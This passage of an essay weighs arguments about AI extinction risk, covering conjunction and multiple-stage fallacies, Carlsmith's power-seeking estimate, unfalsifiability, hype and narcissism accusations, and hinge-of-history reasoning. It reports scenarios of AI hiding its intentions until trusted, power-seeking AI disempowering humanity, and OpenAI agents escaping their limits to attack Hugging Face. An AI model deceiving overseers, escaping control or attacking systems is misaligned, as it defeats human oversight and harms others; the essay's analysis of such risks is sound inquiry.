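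A very improbable story can therefore still be a good reason to worry more. If you thought extinction was nearly impossible because you couldn't see how an AI would cause it, learning of one method should raise your estimate, but only if the method would really work. A biologist's opinion of the quietly spreading weapons would be worth more on that question than a reader's feeling that the story is coherent.

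### Imagining an event

In 1978 the psychologist John Carroll reported an experiment from just before the 1976 US presidential election. Some people imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory was more likely than the others did. Carroll found a similar effect when students imagined a good season for their university's football team.

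Imagining something can also affect what people do. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter described the benefits of cable television to one group of Arizona householders and asked another group to imagine enjoying it themselves. About 47% of the second group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the first.

Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues showed in 1985 that trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. Students at Arizona State University read about a fictitious disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about ones that were hard to imagine, such as a vague sense of disorientation and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine catching the disease. Trying to imagine the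 easy symptoms made the disease seem more likely, but trying to imagine the hard ones made it seem less likely than just reading about it did. People apparently took the difficulty of imagining the event as a sign that it wouldn't happen.

Later research suggests that imagining an event may not be enough to make it seem more likely. In 1987 Ariel Levi and John Pryor asked people to predict the winner of a coming debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Imagining that one of them would win had little effect on the predictions unless people also considered reasons why he might. This makes Carroll's result less secure. "AI 2027" contains both images and reasons, so someone who finishes it more worried may have responded to its account of why companies would race each other, which is a legitimate reason to change an estimate, or to the drones, which are a much worse one.

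These studies give some support to both Pinker and Alexander. If imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, people who spend years writing about extinction probably overestimate its likelihood. But for most people a mind far beyond their own is hard to imagine, more like the inflamed liver than the headache, so asking them to picture how it would defeat everyone could leave them more confident that it won't. None of these experiments was about extinction, and we can't work out how large either error is from ratings of an imaginary disease.

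### Multiplying the steps

Pinker complained in 2023 that a long deduction "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Schwartz and Sober describe this problem for juries in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*. In their example, the plaintiff in a negligence case proves each of three elements to a probability of 60%. A jury that considers the elements one at a time will find for the plaintiff, although the probability that all three are true appears to be only 21.6%. Similarly, a reader who finds each chapter of a book about AI more likely than not can wrongly conclude that the whole story is too.

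Most people don't do this multiplication by instinct. In a 1973 study by Maya Bar-Hillel, people choosing between bets on drawing coloured marbles overestimated the chance of succeeding on every draw in a series and underestimated the chance of succeeding at least once. They preferred a bet that required seven successes in a row, each with a 90% chance, to a single draw with a 50% chance, though the chance of seven successes was about 48% (0.9⁷). They also preferred the single draw to a bet on succeeding at least once in seven tries with a 10% chance each, though the chance of winning that bet was about 52%.

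In a report he made public in April 2021, Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps to estimate a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later more than doubled that estimate.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
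| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than attractive AI that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Small changes to the steps are enough to more than double the total. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives

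0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 12%.

Carlsmith acknowledged how uncertain his numbers were. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Robbins reports that Pinker dismissed Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points", and Carlsmith comes close to saying this about his own. Still, putting the risk at 1% or more is very different from believing that the danger is preposterous.

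#### Too many steps

Splitting a claim into steps can also make its estimated probability too low. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which works out to 0.5⁶, or about 2%. After Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Using 74% for the last two stages together and keeping 50% for each of the others would have nearly tripled the original forecast, to 4.6%.

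Yudkowsky thinks estimates like this go wrong in several ways. A Trump who had already won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, so the late stages deserved better odds. Even people who know this find it hard to imagine being surprised four times and then work out what they would believe. They may also overlook other ways of reaching the result. People are also reluctant to say 95% because it sounds overconfident, so someone who wants a low answer can always get one by adding more steps.

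*the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that this may also help explain why people seem to forget to multiply probabilities. In everyday life, someone who has overcome several obstacles is probably good at overcoming them. A person who doesn't lower the odds at every step may be allowing for that, although it would be a mistake with Bar-Hillel's marbles, where each draw was independent of the last.

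An extreme example of the method is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which multiplied ten steps and got 0.4%, or a typical probability of about 58% per step. In a section on whether its framework is a trick, the paper concedes that once you accept a long chain, "small probabilities are nearly guaranteed". It denies making two of the errors Yudkowsky describes, which are ignoring alternative paths and forgetting to assume the earlier steps when estimating each later one. It doesn't list among the main dangers his point that people avoid high probabilities. Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, but it looks far too confident now. Wennerberg reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected AI to match the researchers at an AI company in 2027.

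Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy" because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Carlsmith also argues that squeezing an argument into one or two steps can hide how much has to go right. He wrote shorter versions of his argument, and versions about how things could go well, to check whether the framing affected his answers. He warned that this might not help much because he was so used to thinking in six steps.

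Pinker is right to be suspicious of arguments with many steps, but how the steps depend on each other matters more than their number. In Carlsmith's argument, the third step matters most, because the later steps become much less likely if safe AI turns out to be about as easy to build as dangerous AI.

### Adding the routes

A single chain covers only one way for something to happen. Suppose there are three independent routes to extinction by AI, perhaps through engineered diseases, nuclear war and the gradual destruction of the environment that people need, and each has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

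1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

Carlsmith accepted that his 5% estimate was a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his six premises were false. He thought these other routes might add a percentage point or two.

A list of routes is as easy to abuse as a list of steps. Ten independent routes at 5% each would give 40%, so a writer who wants a high answer can keep adding routes. The routes to extinction are also far from independent, since nearly all of them require an AI that is very capable and has dangerous goals. If there is a 10% chance of such an AI, and each of the three routes then has a 50% chance, each route still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that at least one of them happens falls to

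0.1 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 9%.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends looking at each route separately, because a single multiplication hides the differences between them. It divides the total risk into existential outcomes that follow a specified catastrophe and those that don't, such as people gradually and permanently losing control. The two groups can't overlap, so their probabilities can be added without assuming they are independent. This is a clearer way to count the risks, but it still requires an estimate of each probability.

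Listing possibilities changes people's estimates even when it adds no information. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The true share was about 92%, so the longer list brought people closer to the truth, but it would have moved them further away if the first group's estimate had been too high.

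### What people leave out

The opposite mistake is to rule out whatever you can't picture. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a chart of reasons a car might fail to start, with a final category for all other problems. People who saw the full chart put about 8% of failures in that category. Others saw a chart with several major causes removed. The missing causes now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to about 47%. This group put it at only 14%, because they mostly failed to notice what was missing.

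An AI more capable than people could find a way to kill everyone that no person has thought of. Someone who can think of three ways, and can see how to prevent each of them, may overlook this and conclude that people are safe. People who warn of extinction often say that a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the winning moves. If the same is true of AI, "AI 2027" could be right about the result even if all its details are wrong.

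However, the chess comparison assumes what Pinker denies. A grandmaster has won thousands of games, and chess has fixed rules and no missing information. Pinker argues that the physical world is full of nuisances that no amount of thinking can remove, and AI has no record of overcoming them on this scale. Unknown obstacles and safeguards are also just as hard to picture as unknown routes to disaster. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and visions of the future like that have usually been wrong.

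The absurdity heuristic, which means rejecting a claim because it sounds strange, is easy to confuse with these doubts about detail. Pinker's objection to chains of assumptions would apply equally to an AI story that sounded ordinary, so the word "preposterous" adds nothing to it.

### Can a story of doom be wrong?

Some critics say no evidence could ever count against the fear of extinction. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate work, made this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares' book in a 2025 essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They object that the book is sure about how everything ends but predicts little that anyone could check beforehand. If today's AI behaves well, a believer can say it is too weak to be dangerous, or that it is pretending. Andreessen goes further and calls claims without testable hypotheses religious speculation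 instead of science, according to *Why They Disagree*.

Some of this difficulty comes from the subject and affects both sides, since nobody can confirm that superintelligence will be safe before somebody builds it. A claim can be impossible to test in time and still be true. If an engineer says a bridge will collapse under the first train, you can ask for her calculations without running a train over it.

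Parts of the argument can be tested earlier. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots", or smaller failures, before any really damaging one. If very capable AI arrives without such failures, his argument loses support. The version in "AI 2027" is harder to test because its AI behaves well until everyone thinks the problem is solved, and people would see the same good behaviour if AI were safe.

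Even someone who takes that possibility seriously can learn from what happens. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe. If it is, you expect visible warning shots with a probability of 50%, because the AI might hide its intentions. If it isn't, you expect them with a probability of 10%. Should no warning shots appear, your estimate ought to fall to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 12%.

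If warning shots do appear, the probability should rise to about 56%. Someone who counts warning shots as evidence of danger must also count their absence as some evidence against it. Barnett and his colleagues have a strong case against anyone who ignores that absence.

The escaped OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are the kind of failure Carlsmith expected, though the damage was far smaller than his figure of a trillion dollars. Sceptics can fairly ask whether the people alarmed by the attack would have been reassured if it hadn't happened.

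Valentine (2025), a member of the worried community, tried to settle this in advance. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed in June 2025 that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation felt basically the same. Valentine suspected that disaster would still seem "just around the corner" then, and compared the mood to a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever without getting any higher. The proposal tries to treat years without disaster as evidence, but Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically the same". AI can do so much more now than in June 2025 that believers will probably say the condition doesn't apply. A critic could answer that they should be reassured because AI has become more capable without causing a catastrophe.

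Forecasts with dates are easier to hold people to. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year. They might be dead or enslaved, or there might have been a war or the release of a biological weapon. If life goes on as usual, that will favour someone who said 1% over Shlegeris by only 99 to 80. But if both made the same forecasts five years running and life went on as usual each time, the evidence would favour the person who said 1% by about three to one, provided that each year was a fresh test.

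Pinker told Alexander that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead of what an audience thinks. A bet on extinction is useless to anyone who expects it, since they could never collect. A bet on Shlegeris's wider forecast would be more practical, because people would still be alive to pay in several of the outcomes he describes.

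## The accusation that the belief is narcissistic

While Pinker objected to the reasoning in stories about the end of humanity, other critics ask what people get out of believing them. It can be flattering to think that your generation, your profession or even your employer will decide whether the species survives. In psychology, narcissism is a personality trait that combines an inflated sense of one's own importance with a need for admiration. Critics of AI warnings more often use words like grandiosity, megalomania or hype to express much the same suspicion.

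### Cegłowski's talk

The best-known version of the accusation is Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of "The Idea That Eats Smart People", a talk the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave at a web conference in Zagreb. It was still attracting new readers nearly ten years later, when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it.

Cegłowski was answering Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he began with the premises he thought Bostrom's argument needed. These were that thinking minds exist, that brains consist of ordinary matter, that minds far smarter than ours are possible, that computers can still get much faster, that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and that it would want to improve itself and would keep doing so. He had little quarrel with the early premises and mostly attacked the last two.

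Many of Cegłowski's objections are jokes with a serious point. He says that Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a war against emus in the 1930s. He also argues that intelligence need not come with ambition, since the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking and playing World of Warcraft.

The animals are poor examples for his argument. People get cats into carriers every day and decide which cats may breed. After the soldiers gave up on the emus, the government paid bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Two smaller kinds of emu, on King Island and Kangaroo Island, had already died out within about three decades of European sailors arriving. The roommate is a better example, because nobody has shown that a very intelligent system must be motivated to do much.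 But companies have no use for an idle AI, so they train their systems to finish tasks.

Cegłowski also took an outside view, judging the belief by the people who held it. In his example, strangers in robes come to your door and persuade you, with an argument you can't fault, that a UFO will arrive in two years. He thought you should still notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He saw similar signs among people who feared AI, who multiplied enormous numbers by tiny probabilities and concluded that their own work mattered more than fighting malaria or preventing war. He called this "a heavy thing to lay on the shoulders" of a 20-year-old programmer. It also reminded him of life under communism, when people were told that ordinary comforts would have to wait until the world had been fixed.

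He also called the belief a religion for atheists, with a god they build themselves, a deadline and a need for donations. He compared the believers to nine-year-olds in a tent who mistake their own shadows for a monster. He thought ambitious people in Silicon Valley imagined a scheming, power-hungry machine because they behaved that way themselves.

Some of these signs are weaker evidence than they seem, since a flood defence campaign also has a deadline and asks for money. Cegłowski introduced this part of the talk by asking what kind of person the belief turns you into, which is a different question from whether it is true. A doctor who discovers a new plague might become arrogant, but people would still be catching the disease.

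He admitted that he preferred to judge from outside because he was easily persuaded. In his twenties, he would park under a streetlight after listening to late-night radio shows about UFOs, convinced that one was about to abduct him. Someone that easy to persuade has good reason to distrust clever arguments in general, but this distrust also keeps him from accepting the correct ones.

Cegłowski's own opening example shows the difficulty of judging a claim by how the people making it look. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They would have looked dreadful to outsiders, as a group of mostly young people in a remote compound who thought their work might end the world. They checked the physics and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski points out that they could trust the answer because they understood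 nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands minds that well, which is a reason to doubt any confident forecast about superintelligence, including a reassuring one.

AI risk also looks different from the outside than it did in 2016. Cegłowski called it "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it with the technology of the time. Researchers can now study how AI agents behave when they escape their limits, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face. The people who warn about the risk now include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anyone who judges the claim by outward appearances ought to judge it differently now.

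### Hype and the companies

By 2026 many of the people warning of extinction worked for the companies building the technology, and critics questioned their financial motives. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic that September prompted more of this criticism. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called the warnings "criti-hype", a term from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this view, insiders who say their product could end the human race are also saying that no work is more important than theirs and that it deserves enormous investment.

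Seymour thinks the researchers sincerely believe what they say, and that the belief gives them a reason to carry on, because they think that if somebody is going to build a dangerous AI, it should be conscientious people like them. A year earlier, O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) described the same attitude in industry "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe.

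People who work at AI companies that warn of extinction can make a lot of money. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth a total of $6.6 billion, an average of about $11 million each.

But the worry is older than the AI companies. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because these concerns go back decades. Alan Turing, who had no AI company to promote, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Krueger allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger to hype their products, which they could do without having invented the worry.

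The commercial explanation also doesn't fit well with who gives the warnings and who dismisses them. Few people have gained more from investment in AI than Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, and he dismisses Hinton's predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most extreme warning, and they want governments to stop anyone from building the technology they warn about. Self-interest could still explain each position, since Huang may fear regulation and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. But if it explains the warning and the dismissal equally well, it doesn't tell you much about either.

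Seymour also makes an argument about the machines, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may describe its behaviour as goal-seeking because this helps them predict it, but he thinks they then mistake the goal for a real cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. This is a fair warning about loose language, but it is less reassuring than he suggests, because a system with no inner life can still act as if it had goals, like the chess program in Yudkowsky and Soares' argument.

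Leigh Phillips replied to Seymour's article the next day in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Writing for the same left-wing readers, Phillips accepts that companies exaggerate but objects to treating whistleblowers as marketers. He wants unions and governments to confront the dangers. The two articles show that people who distrust big technology companies can still disagree about the risk, since believing a company is greedy and careless is an extra reason to fear what it builds.

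### Are insiders less reliable?

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, also thinks the people behind the September warning were sincere. But he says that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators, and that journalists who defer to them forget to ask how they know what they claim.

Ball's best example is a CNN interview in which the departing researcher, asked how AI could kill everyone, pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents, which had already been in the news. Ball remarks that he could have told that story himself. He also complains that hardly anyone asked where Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% came from, and he notes that cognitive scientists despair at what Hinton says about consciousness, despite Hinton's Nobel Prize.

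A month later, Ball came closer to the charge of narcissism in another essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He wrote that Silicon Valley had promoted a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else could understand, and that the men now seemed to believe it. In his account, they think AI is dangerous because their special genius produced it.

Ball adds that companies have an interest besides sales, since a frightening machine gives them an excuse for careless engineering. People described the OpenAI agents as having "gone rogue", as though no company had been responsible. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Still, such carelessness is not reassuring if the same companies go on to build something much more capable.

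Insiders' reliability depends on the subject. People who work with unreleased models should know more than outsiders about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. Benjamin Todd's comparison of forecasts supports this: the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, while most other groups expected far too little. That counts against Ball's suggestion that people in AI have mostly been wrong. But forecasting extinction also requires expertise in disease, war and how governments react in an emergency, which people don't gain by knowing how quickly a model improves.

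Insiders are also a selected group, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted of AI researchers. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, quotes the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks as saying that concern generally rises with seniority. This could mean that people worry more as they learn more, but senior staff have also spent longer among worried colleagues and have more reason than anyone to think of their work as historic.

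### How much a motive matters

A person's motive for wanting a claim to be true doesn't show that the claim is false. The motive matters when you are relying on the person's word, because it affects how likely they would be to make the claim even if it were false.

Suppose you give a 5% chance that AI is on course to kill everyone. A chief executive then warns that it is. You think she would say this with a probability of 60% if the danger were real, and 50% if it weren't, because alarm attracts investors. The warning is only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real, so your estimate should rise to

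(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 5.9%.

Now suppose the warning comes from a researcher who will lose a good job by speaking. You think there is a 20% chance he would speak if the danger were real and a 4% chance if it weren't. He is less likely than the chief executive to say anything, but his warning is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so it should raise your probability that the danger is real from 5% to about 21%.

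A speaker's motive would be decisive only if the speaker were just as likely to give the warning if there were no danger, and you had no other reason to believe it. Even then, your estimate of the danger would return to what it was before the warning, not fall to zero. According to Ball, Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts give this warning. The experts' motives should matter a great deal to someone who believes in the danger only because experts say so, and much less to someone who has worked through the argument about an AI's goals.

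Warnings deserve more attention when the speaker stands to lose something by giving them. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI eventually let him keep them, but he didn't know it would when he refused, so his refusal is hard to explain as an attempt to raise OpenAI's share price.

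Other departures are harder to interpret. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions several earlier ones, including Hinton's from Google in 2023, Ilya Sutskever's and Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in early 2026. Hinton was 75 and could afford to retire. Sutskever soon founded another AI company, and Leike joined Anthropic. An employee who has just sold $11 million of shares can resign on principle without much hardship, and doing so may bring him television interviews.

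When someone makes a sacrifice to give a warning, that also mainly shows they are sincere, which Seymour and Ball already grant. People have died for religions that contradict each other, so at least some of them died for false beliefs. And five warnings from people who worked in the same building and read the same blogs don't provide five times as much evidence as one.

### Flattery on the other side

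Dismissing the danger can be flattering too. In 1950 Turing listed the objections he expected to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called "heads in the sand", was roughly that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing said that people rarely put it so openly, but that most of those who think about the subject are affected by it. He said people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that they must be. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, because they value thinking so highly. He thought the objection called for consolation rather than refutation.

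Sigmund Freud (1917) wrote in *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* that science had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin made people relatives of the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the ego "is not master in its own house". The story about Copernicus and Darwin wasn't originally Freud's, according to Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud*. A machine that outthinks everyone would be an obvious fourth wound, and on this view people who scoff at superintelligence are protecting their pride.

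Freud conveniently used the idea to explain why people refused to believe in psychoanalysis, saying that it hurt their self-love. But many of his critics had good reasons. Few psychiatrists today would accept his claim in the same essay that neuroses are, in effect, diseases of the sexual function. Copernicus and Darwin also met resistance, and they were right about the Earth's motion and our descent from other animals. If people reacted to all three theories with wounded pride, you can't use that reaction to judge which theories are true.

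The charge also doesn't apply to many sceptics. Cegłowski explicitly accepted that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and Yann LeCun has spent his career trying to build machines that think. Neither is making what Turing called the "heads in the sand" objection. The charge fits better when someone is sure that a machine could never do some admired human thing, then chooses a new thing each time a machine does it.

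Both charges can apply to the same belief. The prospect of extinction by AI is humiliating for the species but rather glamorous for the engineers. A critic who finds the humiliation hard to accept may notice only that the belief flatters the engineers.

### Living at the decisive moment

One form of the accusation is statistical and doesn't require guessing at anyone's feelings. Very few of all the people who will ever live can decide how everything turns out, so anyone who believes they are one of those few needs extremely good evidence.

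Derek Parfit thought that we live at an unusually important time, which he called the hinge of history. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) defines this more precisely as the claim that a given amount of money or effort, spent directly rather than invested, can be expected to do more good now than at any other time. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, thinks this is quite unlikely. But in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he wrote that those in the movement who care most about the distant future generally seem to give it a probability above 10%.

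One of his arguments starts from the number of people who may still be born. If humanity settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, he estimates, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The chance that a randomly chosen one would be among the million most influential is

10^6 / 10^24 = 10^-18.

His other argument, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* calls inductive, is that influence has tended to grow with knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 knew too little science to have much idea how to improve the distant future, and held moral views that now seem badly wrong. People in 2400 may think the same about us, and be better able to act.

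#### An example with centuries

It is easier to see how this works with centuries than with people. An early draft of MacAskill's argument used an expected future of at least a million centuries, which gives each one a chance of about one in a million of being the most influential. Suppose that someone who starts from there observes that people are about to build machines smarter than themselves. Suppose also that this was bound to happen in the most influential century, but happens in only one ordinary century in 1,000. The observation multiplies the odds by 1,000, and the probability becomes

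1,000 / (1,000 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%.

That evidence is impressive, but the claim is still very improbable. To raise its probability to 10%, the person would need evidence about 111,000 times as likely to appear in the most influential century as in an ordinary one.

Evidence can be strong enough to justify believing something that was very unlikely beforehand. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, you should believe it. But the newspaper has a reliable way to find out which number won, and nobody has a similarly reliable way to find out how important a century is.

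The weak point in the calculation is the starting probability of one in a million, which treats every century as equally likely to be decisive. There are reasons to expect the decisive century to come early. Early choices can affect everyone who comes later, but nobody in the year 50,000 can prevent extinction in the year 2100. A species also gains the power to destroy itself only once. The philosopher Toby Ord was among those who replied to MacAskill's post that the starting probability should favour early times.

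One simple way to do this is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not yet happened in n periods, and you know nothing else about it, the rule gives it a chance of 1 / (n + 2) of happening in the next one. Humans have been around for about 3,000 centuries. If none of those was decisive, the chance for the next is 1 in 3,002, and the same observation about machines now gives

1,000 / (1,000 + 3,001) ≈ 25%.

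Both calculations use the same evidence, but changing the starting assumption turns a claim that looks like a delusion into one that a sensible person might well worry about. Laplace's rule isn't obviously right either, since it depends on when you start counting and on whether an earlier event, such as the invention of farming, was already the decisive one. But the choice between the two assumptions has little to do with modesty.

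#### A short future changes the sum

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds a different problem. MacAskill's number assumes that a trillion trillion people will follow us. Someone who fears extinction denies that this is assured. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, and it contains 7.7 billion people, the probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least

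0.1 × (1,000,000 / 7,700,000,000) ≈ 0.000013.

That is still only about 1 in 77,000, but it is about thirteen orders of magnitude more than 10^-18. Nearly all of that probability comes from the small chance that the future will be short, because a person is more likely to be among the most important people in a short history. Andreas Mogensen also points out that MacAskill's definition has an odd consequence. If being at the hinge of history means that an enormous future will follow, anyone who knew they were at the hinge could stop worrying about extinction.

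The same kind of statistical reasoning can also suggest that humanity will end soon. Being among the first 120 billion or so people would be an astonishing coincidence if a trillion trillion were going to live, but not if humanity ends soon. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed this idea into the doomsday argument. Many philosophers reject it, partly because they doubt that you can treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. That doubt applies equally to the 10^-18 figure.

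Someone can think that AI may kill everyone without thinking that this is the most important time in history. Worse dangers could come later, or there could be nothing anyone can do, and MacAskill himself says that a time of high risk that nobody could reduce wouldn't count as influential. The argument from numbers is a good reply to someone who says that their own research will determine the fate of the galaxy, but a weak reply to someone who says that a machine might be dangerous.

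### Doomsdays that did not come

A cruder argument is that people have always made such predictions. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer writes that belief in an imminent break in history recurs throughout the human record, and he attributes it partly to a natural tendency to assume that we live in the most important time. Modern prophets reply that they are smarter than the earlier ones, but deBoer says the earlier ones thought so too.

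Predictions of the end of the world have a poor record. The American preacher William Miller led thousands of people to expect the return of Christ on 22 October 1844. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster, announced Judgement Day for 21 May 2011 and then moved the end of the world to October. Doyle, a British writer, recalls a secular case, the ecologist Guy McPherson's forecast that no humans would be left on Earth by 2026. McPherson's forecast is the closest of these to predictions about AI because he had relevant training and proposed a physical mechanism, but it was still wrong.

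*The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (M. F. Robbins, 2026) gives an older example. In 1014, with Vikings ravaging England, Archbishop Wulfstan of York preached that the world was in haste and nearing its end. Robbins sees apocalypse as a preoccupation of elites, then and now, while ordinary people have more pressing problems. But we know very little about what English peasants thought in 1014, because hardly any of them could write. Wulfstan was also right to be alarmed, because although the world didn't end, the Danes conquered England within about two years.

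If a prediction of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it. A list of only failed predictions is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small, and so is humanity's survival so far.

The list of failed predictions is better evidence about people than about AI. It shows that people confidently predict the end at a steady rate even when no end is near, so another prediction is little cause for alarm by itself. A prediction deserves serious attention only if its reasons differ from those behind the failed ones. William Miller took his date from the Book of Daniel, and no measurement could have corrected him. People who fear AI can at least point to systems whose abilities anyone can test.

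Smaller disasters leave survivors who can confirm that a prediction was right, and the record of such predictions is more mixed. Engineers and journalists warned for years that a strong hurricane could flood New Orleans, as one did in 2005. Epidemiologists warned of a pandemic long before COVID-19. These cases are only partly comparable to AI, because there had been earlier floods and pandemics to learn from. But they show that people who constantly warn about a danger are sometimes experts on it.

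### Who expects the end of the world?

Belief in an approaching end is too common to be a sign of unusual vanity. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of American adults said humanity was living in the end times. Most of them presumably don't think their own work will cause the end.

The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues studied beliefs about the end of the world in the United States and Canada. They found that people differ in how near they think the end is, whether they expect humans or God to cause it, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good. Participants who thought humans would cause the end saw global risks as more dangerous, and were more willing to support drastic action against them, than those who thought God would.

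Cegłowski's comparison with religion fits enthusiasts who hope that a friendly superintelligence will make them immortal better than it fits people who fear extinction by AI. Those who fear extinction believe that people would cause it, that it would be terrible and that people might still prevent it. Christians who look forward to the Second Coming believe none of these things about it.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether narcissistic people are more likely to expect extinction from AI.

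The closest research is on conspiracy theories. In 2016 the psychologist Aleksandra Cichocka and colleagues reported that narcissistic people were more inclined to believe them. The same might be true of the belief that AI could cause extinction, since both kinds of belief let people feel they have seen what others have missed. But people who believe a conspiracy theory think a hidden group is plotting, whereas AI researchers publish their warnings under their own names.

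In 2024 Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues studied how personality relates to general attitudes to AI. Agreeable people and younger people tended to view AI more favourably, and people prone to conspiracy beliefs less favourably. They also measured narcissism, but it didn't stand out. The study doesn't test the accusation directly, because it measured general attitudes rather than the expectation that AI will kill everyone, and it surveyed ordinary people rather than the AI insiders whom Seymour and Ball had in mind. A fair test would need to give the same questionnaire to worried and unworried people inside AI companies, and to measure their pride in human intelligence as well as in their own.

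## A public warning in September 2026 and what the polls found

The September 2026 resignation, which critics called a sales pitch, introduced millions of people to the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Within a week, pollsters were asking people what they thought of the idea.

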